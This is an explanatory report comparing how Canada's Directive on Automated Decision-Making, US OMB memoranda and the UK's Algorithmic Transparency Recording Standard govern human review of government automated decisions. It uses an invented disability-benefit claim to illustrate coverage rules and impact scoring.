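# Government directives on human review of automated decisions in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

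## What are these directives, and why do they call for human review?

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a visa, which businesses to inspect and which applicants to interview for a public job. Some of this software makes the decision itself, and some produces a score, summary or recommendation for an official, who then decides. The central governments of Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom have written rules for how their own departments use such software. Canada's rules are in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The US rules are in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' budgets and management. The UK's are in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS).

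Much of the argument about these rules concerns human review, in which a person checks, makes or reconsiders a decision that involves an automated system. The Canadian and US rules require it for the highest-stakes decisions. The UK standard requires publishing information about tools, and the UK's rules on human involvement are mostly in data protection law.

### An invented benefit claim

In this invented case, a woman with multiple sclerosis claims a disability benefit. Software processes her form and medical records and gives the claim a score from 0 to 100 for how likely she is to meet the eligibility rules. She scores 28. The formula lowers the score for any long gap in treatment, and she had no hospital appointments for eight months. A letter from her family doctor, on page eleven of the file, explains that she had moved house and was waiting for a place at a new clinic. An officer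 opens the claim, sees the score at the top of the screen, skims the form and refuses the benefit.

The refusal is an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, defines that as a decision by an authorised official, under powers from Parliament or the Crown, "that affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The software is an automated decision system, which the same text defines as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including everything from fixed rules to machine learning. The software did not itself refuse anyone, but it meets this definition because it assists. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists a score that an officer sees during the process as one form of partial automation, and the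 directive applies to it even though the officer makes the final decision. The US and UK tests of coverage differ.

The officer did carry out a human review of a sort. If he had read the doctor's letter and granted the benefit despite the score, that would have been an override, meaning a human reviewer's departure from the system's output. Overrides can be wrong, since an officer can reject a sound score out of haste or prejudice. If he refused the benefit because the score was low and he saw no need to look further, he showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Automation bias is hard to detect from the record, because an officer who studied every page and agreed with the score leaves the same entry in the file as one who looked only at the first screen.

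*When is a decision automated* describes a real tool that worked in a similar way. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" system that sorted applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Officers still handled the applications, but they gave each one more or less scrutiny depending on its level. The practice stayed unknown until 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged it as discriminatory and opaque.

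### Three points at which a person can act

Someone could have caught the mistake in the benefit claim before the decision, at the decision or after it.

Before the officer opened the file, a caseworker could have checked the software's data against the original documents, or manually reviewed every claim scoring under 30. A check this early can remove a bad score before it influences anyone, but it also takes staff time on many claims that have nothing wrong with them.

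The officer has the power to depart from the score when making the decision. How useful that power is depends on whether he has time to read eleven pages, understands what lowers a score, and can disagree with it without getting into trouble for slow work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, likewise holds that the effectiveness of oversight in general depends heavily on design and practice, and that riskier processing calls for more formal and robust checks (EDPS, 2026).

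After the refusal, the claimant can seek recourse, which means any route for challenging a decision, such as reconsideration, appeal or court review. A different official then looks at the claim with the claimant's own account of what went wrong, which the earlier officials lacked. But this check happens only if she knows she can ask for it and has the strength to do so. It also rarely catches benefits granted by mistake, since hardly anyone appeals against them.

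The phrase "a human in the loop" means little unless the reader knows at what stage the person is involved and what that person can see.

### Procedural fairness

The case for human review rests on procedural fairness, a principle that predates automated decisions. It requires a public body to hear the person affected, give reasons, and leave the decision to someone unbiased. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says in the directive's definitions that the degree of procedural fairness the law requires increases or decreases with the significance of the decision and its impact on rights and interests. For example, a decision about a disability benefit requires more procedural fairness than one about a parking permit.

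These protections began as a check on officials. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* traces set procedures and appeals to an understanding that human decision-makers can make mistakes and are not always fair. The automated decision rules now use people as a check on machines, but nothing in the tradition of procedural fairness supports the idea that a person's presence is enough to make a decision fair.

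A scoring system makes each part of the principle harder to satisfy. The principle requires a hearing, and the claimant did put her case through her doctor's letter, but the formula had no place for it and only a person could have given it any weight. The principle also requires reasons, and "28" is not a reason she can answer. In *Evolving AI-based automation*, an analysis of EU public law, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that detailed reasoning, especially about the information and data behind a decision, is a precondition for any kind of human review and contributes to effective remedies. On that view, an official on appeal needs the reasons as much as the claimant does, because the score alone gives the official nothing to examine.

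Bias is the hardest problem. A biased formula affects every claim it handles, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only his own caseload. An independent reviewer might notice the pattern but might also adopt it, as the challengers feared with the visa tool. Human review is only a partial remedy, and the Canadian directive combines it with bias testing before a system goes live and monitoring of outcomes afterwards.

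The Canadian government explicitly links its directive to administrative law. The preamble commits the government to using artificial intelligence in a way compatible with transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes adding that the purpose is to make decision-making processes "fair and unbiased". OMB frames its own rules in terms of public trust, civil rights and civil liberties, though its provision for appeals addresses many of the same concerns.

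### The three instruments

Canada's directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for managing the federal government, and the Board's Secretariat administers it. The directive applies to roughly 97 federal institutions. Before putting a system into use, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The score determines the system's impact level, from level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to level IV, for very high impacts that are often irreversible. Higher levels carry more duties. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make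 the final decision. At every level, the department must tell people what recourse they have. Procedural fairness similarly requires more protection where more is at stake.

The current US instrument is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known by its number, M-25-21. OMB addressed it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including the independent regulators. Its main device is a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must:

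- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate the system;
- ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability;
- offer affected people "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

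An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these practices, unless its Chief AI Officer has waived one or more of them. OMB treats overseeing the system and reviewing challenged decisions as separate duties, so an agency can meet one without meeting the other.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) belongs to the Government Digital Service, the central unit for digital government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* states that the standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) if they deliver public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. It is recommended for the rest of the public sector. Organisations describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool in an ATRS record, which is published in a public repository. The approach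 relies on openness. Outsiders who can see that a tool exists can ask questions about it, which nobody could do about visa streaming before 2020. Data protection law, rather than the standard, covers whether a person took a real part in a decision, through the test of meaningful human involvement. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is still working on this, and ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the test inconsistently.

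All three are instructions to government bodies, not general statutes on AI. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers the 2023 changes, is typical in form. It is a message from the federal Chief Information Officer to deputy heads, the senior officials who run departments. None of the three directives would apply to a private insurer that scored the same woman's claim for a disability policy.

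Writers disagree about how binding these directives are. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the Canadian directive one of the first binding rules anywhere on government use of automated decisions. Mabkhout, in a French-language legal article that uses the same directive as its example, argues that directives guide official discretion but are not truly legally binding. Both can be right, because a department that ignores the directive may face consequences from the Treasury Board under the Financial Administration Act, but that does not mean a refused claimant can enforce the directive in court. Canada has no general AI statute. A bill to create one lapsed before the 2025 election, and the privacy bill of June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, although it contains some duties on automated decision-making.

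### Timeline

The Canadian dates below come from the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The main account of the UK's move from trials to a requirement is *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) by the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, the government team that shared responsibility for the standard at the time.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Canada | The government launches the directive, which takes effect on 1 April |
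| April 2020 | Canada | All new systems must comply |
| April 2021 | Canada | Amendments after comments from stakeholders |
| 2021 | UK | First version of the transparency standard, with trials to follow |
| April 2023 | Canada | Amendments widen the scope and add measures on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review |
| February 2024 | UK | The government announces that the standard will become a requirement for departments |
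| March 2024 | US | OMB issues M-24-10, with safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI |
| December 2024 | UK | The government publishes the policy on scope and exemptions |
| April 2025 | US | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 |
| June 2025 | Canada | Amendments on transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring |

In 2025, the new US administration changed the policy less than might be expected. M-25-21 merged the two earlier categories into one, high-impact AI, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents as a way to track uses that need heightened care. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that OMB also kept the waiver process and added an explicit duty to disclose waivers publicly. The old deadline for the safeguards was 1 December 2024, and the new memorandum gave agencies until April 2026, a year after its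 issue.

In drafts of the 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use the findings to correct problems. Without records of overrides, a department has little way of knowing whether its officers ever disagree with a system.

M-25-21 remained the governing US memorandum in the autumn of 2026. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract terms for buying large language models and leaves M-25-21 in place. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's revised internal policy, effective September 2026, adds provisions on sharing code and models that match M-25-21. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources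 agency, advised departments on which hiring tools count as high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the agency generally does not consider a tool high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the result. Human review can then exempt a tool from the other safeguards, so the quality of that review matters more.

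Canada's directive also remains in force. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, from January 2026, tells departments to consult it before they adopt AI, and systems that predate the June 2025 amendments had until 24 June 2026 to comply with them, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a vendor's guide. Responsibility for the directive may change. In September 2026 the prime minister launched Digital Transformation Canada, which will take over "selected functions" of the Treasury Board Secretariat, according to *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026), but it is unclear from that wording who will be responsible for the directive. The UK standard also remains in force, with a revised template for records, and in January 2025 the government committed to building on it.

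## Which government systems are covered, and which fall outside?

Coverage depends heavily on how each instrument treats the official who makes the final decision. In Canada, that official's involvement does not affect coverage, while in the United States, an official's independent review can take a use out of the high-impact category. The UK standard covers any tool that significantly influences a decision, whoever makes it.

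### Canada's five conditions

The Government of Canada issued its guide to the directive's scope in June 2024 and updated it a year later. The directive applies only to a system that meets all five of these conditions:

1. A federal department uses it.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. It plays a part in an administrative decision.
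4. It assists or replaces human judgment.
5. It is in production, meaning that it affects real clients.

Administrative decisions include rulings on permits, benefits, entry to Canada, appointments to the public service and the sale of new drugs, as well as decisions to investigate someone's conduct. The person affected may be Canadian or foreign. The 2023 amendments extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening, so that person may also be a federal employee. The directive does not cover decisions that do not directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges, and departments should ask their lawyers when they are unsure whether a decision does.

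The condition about judgment does not depend on how advanced the technology is. Software that applies simple rules meets the condition if staff wrote those rules from their own experience and the software now applies them in place of a person. Software that only does arithmetic, or that applies a clear criterion from a statute or regulation, does not meet it. The Government of Canada gives the example of a system that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over because the regulation sets that age limit.

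Software can therefore fall outside the directive even if it rejects a 17-year-old without human review, because a clear age limit leaves nothing to judge. Software that only summarises a file for an officer is covered, because summarising involves choosing what the officer will see. The table pairs some of the government's other examples.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine defined | Sorting applications by age or province under a rule in legislation |
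| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| A summary of a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility | A summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A tool that screens résumés and picks candidates for interview | A check that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field |
| An estimate of the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | A cost calculation from published prices and formulas |

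A pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about even a few real clients. Tests on sample data do not count, because the government did not want to burden researchers or discourage experiments.

The drafting history shows that the government meant the directive to cover systems that only advise. The scope clause once referred to systems used to "recommend or make" an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a consultation document, explained that departments could misread "recommend" as a high threshold, when the intent had always been to include any automated system that influences the decision-making process. It proposed replacing the word with "support" and described the change as a clarification that would not alter the scope. The final 2023 text instead covers any system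 used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client", which includes a score that an officer merely takes into account.

### Canada's gaps

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects federal taxes, is probably the excluded body that affects the most people. Its founding statute takes it out of the directive, as another statute does for the Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment. In the spring of 2026, the CRA told Global News (2026) that it was using 19 AI systems, including a chatbot for general questions, and that AI made no decisions on personal taxes. The article then described the directive as applying to automated systems across the government's work without mentioning the CRA's exclusion, which could lead readers to think the agency is covered. Even from a department that is covered, the same assurance would not show that its systems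 were exempt, because the directive's duties also apply to systems that score or sort files for an officer.

The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, although it covers the Department of National Defence. Its 2023 text excludes the agents of Parliament too, watchdogs that include the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. Under that text, excluded agencies can adopt the requirements by agreement with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat.

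Canada's directive covers systems from before April 2020 only if a department significantly modifies them. Otherwise, they can run indefinitely without an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Improving a system's analytical capabilities, extending it to a new group of clients, or using it for a related or different service counts as a significant modification. Security patches, routine maintenance and a simple move to cloud hosting do not. Retraining a model on new data counts only if it significantly affects the model's capabilities or functioning. Whether it does is open to dispute, because retraining can change who gets a low score even when the software looks the same.

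Canada's national security systems fall outside the requirements because of a separate government policy on digital services. The government still asks departments that use these systems in administrative decisions to meet as many of the requirements as they can without harming national security. For example, it suggests that a department could skip a particular disclosure and meet the rest, and it notes that publishing an impact assessment is sometimes possible. It describes its direction on the subject as "evolving". A department whose system is covered can ask a central review board, with reasons, for an exception to a specific requirement.

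### High-impact AI in the United States

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 covers most executive agencies but excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, and its rules on high-impact AI do not bind the intelligence agencies. The memorandum applies only to AI, which OMB defines to exclude any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Under this definition, a very simple statistical model counts as AI if it learned from data, but a long, complicated formula that staff wrote by hand does not, whereas Canada's directive covers both.

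The full definition of high-impact AI spells out which effects on rights or safety count. The output must be a principal basis for a decision or action that affects at least one of the following:

- a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
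- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information.

The two earlier categories in M-24-10, rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI, roughly match the first three items above and the rest, respectively. Merging them changed little about which interests count for a benefits tool, since access to government services already counted.

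Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, a phrase OMB did not define. The "a" suggests that an output can qualify without being the only basis. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it accepts in a footnote that AI may be part of a process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

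OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical safety, such as controlling traffic systems, moving industrial robots or handling hazardous chemicals. Others cover medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, limits on the reach of protected speech, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. The entry on public benefits includes deciding applications, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. The entry on federal employment includes screening before hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

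To rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact, an agency official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the determination at any time. OMB sees the written notice only if it asks. Under a waiver, by contrast, the use remains high-impact, but the agency excuses it from particular safeguards.

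The wording of the list is also partly circular. OMB presumes a listed use to be high-impact when the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the point an agency would want to dispute. An agency could conclude that the presumption doesn't apply when the output carries little weight, so it needs no written determination. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is stricter and treats a use in a listed category as high-impact until the agency documents otherwise.

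The United States exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices, but Canada does not. To qualify, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's Chief AI Officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

### How human review can take a use out of the category

OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) advises that an official's independent review generally means that a hiring tool's output is not a principal basis for the decision. Such a use is exempt because the official's own review justifies the decision, which would therefore stand without the AI's output, and not merely because a person oversees the tool.

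Résumé screening shows how demanding this is on paper. It falls in a presumed high-impact category, and OPM would treat it as outside the definition only under conditions such as these:

- The AI's output identifies the documents behind each finding, and the official can open them.
- The official reviews the whole application package, including but not limited to the AI's summary, and compares it with the eligibility requirement.
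- The official justifies the decision from the underlying record and would reach the same result from the source documents themselves.
- The agency samples the results for accuracy, with particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant.

OPM applies similar reasoning to tools that score and rank candidates, which is a bolder step because a ranking is so close to the decision. An official must be able to trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and confirm that the plan produces that score. If nobody can review how the AI arrived at a score, the score is likely a principal basis for the decision, even if an official certifies it.

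OPM calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". If officials in practice approve outputs without looking at the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, whatever its procedures require. The same applies if an official rejects a candidate and the recorded reasons merely restate the AI's. OPM's model form for determinations commits the agency to reconsider its determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented.

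The OPM memo covers only hiring, and OMB's memorandum prevails where the two conflict. OPM consulted OMB in developing its views but does not present them as official OMB determinations. Each agency decides for itself which uses are high-impact, and agencies reclassified uses in 2026. If an agency finds that a hiring tool is not high-impact, other duties still apply, including veterans' preference, disability accommodation, privacy protections, auditable records and any existing route for reconsidering an adverse eligibility decision.

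OPM is promoting AI partly to help agencies reduce the average time to hire to 80 days, but an official who reads every package in full uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. Officials will be tempted to read only the summary, record a plausible reason and move on. An agency that allows this loses its basis for the exemption, but may not find out for a long time.

### The UK's test for tools and public bodies

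The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a body to publish a record for an algorithmic tool that either has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the general public. The tool must be in use, either as a pilot or in full production.

A tool has "significant influence" if it meaningfully assists or supplements a decision, even if it only sorts or scores cases at an early stage. A process has public effect if, for example, it affects someone's rights or eligibility for a programme. The mandate does not cover handwriting-recognition software when archivists use it on old documents, but it can cover such software when a department uses it on paper application forms, because the software may misread some people's handwriting more often than others'.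 The mandate usually does not cover models that inform general policy, such as a forecast of demand for a service.

The UK's ATRS criterion on direct interaction with the public covers tools that Canada and the United States would mostly exclude. A website chatbot that points people to the right page needs an ATRS record, while Canada lists the same kind of chatbot as out of scope. The UK definition of an algorithmic tool refers to "complex algorithms" without specifying how complex they must be. According to earlier guidance from the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, how a tool is used typically matters more than its complexity.

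The UK mandate covers ministerial and non-ministerial departments and public-facing arm's-length bodies. The first phase of the rollout covered 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs. Unlike Canada, the UK therefore covers its tax authority. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act are exempt, as are arm's-length bodies with no public-facing work, which likely included the National Infrastructure Commission. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out a plan to extend the rollout to the remaining arm's-length bodies.

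The mandate leaves out many of the bodies that people deal with most. Camden Council in London, for example, had no duty to publish a record for RentSense, which identifies tenants falling behind on rent, but chose to do so. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request from 2024 explains that policing is operationally independent and that the standard was not mandatory for police forces. The department had received two police records, one on a tool called DARAT and one on an analysis of sexual convictions, and had published both.

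In the UK, exemptions from publication follow freedom of information law. The government tells officials to imagine that someone has requested a full internal version of a tool's record. If they would release all of it, they publish all of it. If they would redact parts, they remove those parts or describe them more generally, such as by giving the type of data instead of naming each dataset. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. The government expects this last case to be rare, but outsiders cannot count the tools withheld this way. The government also warns departments against using commercial confidentiality too freely, since its suppliers should accept this degree of openness.

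### The benefit claim under the three tests

The disability claim described earlier would fall under all three instruments if a department had built the scoring tool in 2022 by training it on past claims, and the officer had refused the benefit because the score was 28. Canada's directive would apply because the score is an assessment in an administrative decision. In the United States, the use is in a presumed category, and the score was a principal basis for the refusal. In the UK, the government's example of a tool in scope is a machine learning score that helps a department determine eligibility for benefits.

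The results diverge when one fact changes at a time.

| Change to the facts | Canada's directive | US minimum practices | UK record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wrote every rule in the formula | Applies | Do not apply, because the tool is not AI | Required, if the algorithm counts as complex |
| Officers read each file in full and justify decisions from the documents | Applies | May not apply, if the agency documents this | Required |
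| The tool is in a small trial with real claimants | Applies | Do not apply, if the pilot meets the conditions | Required |
| The tool dates from 2018 and has barely changed | Does not apply | Apply | Required |
| The national tax authority runs the benefit | Does not apply | Apply | Required |

The main contrast, in the second row, is that a careful officer could take the whole tool out of the US safeguards but makes no difference to coverage in Canada or the UK. A benefits agency would have to apply OPM's reasoning to exclude its tool this way, since the hiring memo does not address benefits.

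An agency makes this determination once for each use, but the quality of review varies from file to file. The agency might document in good faith that officers read every page, and most officers might do so. If one officer looked only at the first screen before refusing a claim, that claimant would have been refused with the help of a tool exempt from the minimum practices. OPM's functional test would return the use to the high-impact category if skimming were common, but a sample might miss a few careless refusals.

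### The arguments for each approach

The Canadian approach prevents a department from escaping its duties by adding an official to the process. It also covers the influence that is hardest to see, where a score shapes what an officer looks for. *When is a decision automated*, which examines migration and asylum, similarly criticises how EU law defines and categorises automated decisions. The drawback is paperwork for tools that may do little harm, since a department must complete an impact assessment even for software that only summarises a file for a diligent officer. Canada limits this paperwork by attaching few duties to its lower impact levels, and it accepts that some fully automatic refusals under clear legal rules will go unassessed.

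The UK can apply a broad test because the duty it imposes is light. Most teams need about three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), some departments seeking spending approval for digital projects must explain how they meet the commitment, but answering "no" does not mean automatic rejection. The government was more selective about which bodies to bind because it wanted to spare small organisations that were unlikely to have any relevant tools, a reason that is weaker for councils and police forces.

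The argument for the American approach is that safeguards should be proportionate to the anticipated risk, as OMB wants. OPM argues that agencies may be making hiring less efficient and lowering its quality by failing to adopt AI. If an official has read the evidence and reached an independent conclusion, the AI's summary is not much different from a junior colleague's note, which requires no impact assessment. The test could also improve human review by rewarding agencies that take it seriously.

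That argument is sound when reviewers exercise their own judgment. But the minimum practices include training operators and monitoring for adverse effects, which are among the main ways an agency would learn that its reviewers had started to defer to the system. OMB no longer requires these practices for a use once a determination takes it out of the category. OPM's sampling condition partly fills this gap for hiring, but a benefits agency that adopted the reasoning without the condition would have few ways to detect such deference.

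## How does Canada decide when a person must make the final decision?

In Canada, a person must make the final decision when a system's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) places it at Level III or higher. Two systems that do similar work can therefore fall under different rules because their scores differ by a few points.

### How the questionnaire produces a level

The risk questions raise a system's score, and the mitigation questions can lower it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed these maximum scores in May 2026:

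| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Each answer carries a fixed number of points. In an example that the Government of Canada gives in the tool's public code, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none.

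The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which dates from the spring before the June 2025 amendments, gives the wording of the questions. The project questions include whether the programme serves groups that face discrimination and whether it faces frequent lawsuits. The algorithm questions include whether the process is hard to explain and whether the model keeps learning in use. The impact questions cover whether the system will make the decision or only support an officer, and whether the work calls for judgment or discretion. The department also rates how reversible the effects are, how long they last, and how much they affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances. The data questions cover personal information, security classification, the number of sources, and the use of free text or images.

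Data carries slightly more points than impact. As a result, a system with the highest possible scores for decision and impact would only be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere, and no person would have to make the decision. It would have 60 points, or 35.5% of the total. A real benefits tool would also gain points for using personal information, but even with the highest scores for decision and impact, it would need about 27 more points from the other four areas to reach Level III.

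The total from the risk questions is the raw impact score. If the department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its raw score stands. If it earns 80% or more, it deducts 15% of the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level:

- Level I: 0% to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: 76% to 100%

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase. It completes the AIA again before launch to confirm that the answers match the system it built, and publishes this second version. After that, it must review and update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, and only a new AIA can change the level.

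### What the 15% credit can remove

Suppose the scoring tool in the disability benefit case has a raw score of 95. That is 56.2% of 169, which puts the tool at Level III, so an officer must make the final decision on every claim.

The department then counts its mitigation points. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so it needs at least 62 points to qualify for a deduction. With 62, it deducts 14.25 points from the raw score, which leaves 80.75, or 47.8%, and moves the tool to Level II. Under the directive, the department could then let the formula refuse claims without an officer, although the law that created the benefit might still require an official to decide.

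Any raw score from 87 to 99 crosses the line in this way. The exact limits depend on rounding, because the published bands leave a gap between 50% and 51%:

| Treatment of scores between 50% and 51% | Raw scores that the credit moves from Level III to Level II |
|---|---|
| Everything above 50% is Level III | 85 to 99 |
| Round to the nearest whole percentage | 86 to 100 |
| Drop the fraction | 87 to 101 |

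The credit also lowers the level at the other boundaries. It moves raw scores of 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, which requires no peer review. It moves raw scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III, where the head of the department, rather than the Treasury Board, can approve the system.

There is a reasonable case for the credit. It gives departments a reason to test their data for bias, keep an audit trail and set up a way to challenge decisions. A system with these safeguards may well treat people better than a careless one in which a tired officer makes the final decision. The credit is also hard to earn by accident, since a department can miss only 15 of the 77 points and still qualify.

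But the credit rewards some things that departments must do anyway. The mitigation questions cover testing, monitoring and recourse, which are required at every level. A department could also skip consultation entirely, lose all ten points for it, and still qualify with 62 of the remaining 67. One mitigation question is whether the system bases its output on all the information that the client provided. The truthful answer for the disability tool is "No", because the formula had no place for the doctor's letter, but the department could still receive the credit.

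The deduction also mixes the likelihood of an error with the harm the error does. In the directive's 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes Level III decisions as having high impacts that can be difficult to reverse. An audit trail may help someone find a mistake afterwards, but by then a wrongly refused claimant has gone months without income. The directive bases the duties on the scored level, not this description, so a decision that fits the description of Level III can carry the duties of Level II.

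One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a tool that manages the employment insurance workload, shows how the scoring works. It used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scale, which had 51 risk questions worth 126 points in total, 34 mitigation questions worth 46, and the same rule for the credit. The tool's raw score was 30, or 23.8%, which put it at Level I. Its mitigation score was 29, or 63% of the maximum, which was too low for the credit. With three more risk points, it would have been at Level II and needed a peer review.

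Level I did not require a person to take part directly in the employment insurance decisions, but people still took part. Officers recalculated a file when a client asked about it, and a separate branch reviewed contentious issues. The impact level sets a minimum, so a department can involve people more than the level requires.

### Answers that a department does not know

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions, because an unknown risk scores the same as the smallest one.

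Suppose a department buys a scoring tool whose true raw score is 89, which is Level III. The supplier will not explain parts of the model, so the team cannot answer two questions whose riskier answers are worth three points each. Following the instruction, the team records 83 points, or 49.1%. Its lack of knowledge about the tool therefore lowers the rating to Level II before the department has claimed any credit for mitigation.

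The instruction makes more sense for the first assessment, when the design is unfinished and many answers are unknown. If every unknown counted as the worst case, early results would be alarming and of little use. By the second assessment, the system is about to affect people, and if a department still cannot say whether its model is explainable, that uncertainty is itself a risk. The official instruction is the same for both assessments.

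Some questions reduce the problem. The 2025 wording lets a department answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination. The department must explain that answer, so readers of the published assessment can see what the department does not know. The Secretariat also warns departments to be ready to supply documentary evidence if asked.

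### What the person must do at each level

In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published its proposed wording for the June 2025 amendments. The table compares the 2023 text with that proposal.

| | 2023 text | Wording proposed in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels I and II | The system may decide without direct human involvement. | The system may decide without direct human involvement. People take part in quality assurance and can override its decisions. |
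| Levels III and IV | The process must have specific points for human intervention. A human must make the final decision. | The process must have clearly defined human involvement. People review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and can override it. A human must make the final decision. |
| All levels | No duty to record overrides. | The department documents overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and uses them to find and correct problems. |

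The proposal is only an approximate guide to the duties now in force. The numbering changed between the draft and the final directive, with the duty to consult lawyers moving from subsection 6.3.10 to 6.3.12. Under the Secretariat's current AIA guidance, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

The 2023 text specifies when a person must decide, but very little about how. The officer in the disability case would have satisfied it by opening the claim and making the final decision, even though he looked at little besides the score. Under the proposed wording, he would have had to review the score for accuracy and appropriateness, which would have been hard without reading the letter on page eleven.

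The proposed wording would also affect the lower levels. Under the 2023 text, a department running a Level II system did not need anyone who could reverse a particular result before the client complained. A duty of quality assurance requires someone to look for errors, but not to check every file, so a claimant at Level II could still receive a refusal that nobody had read.

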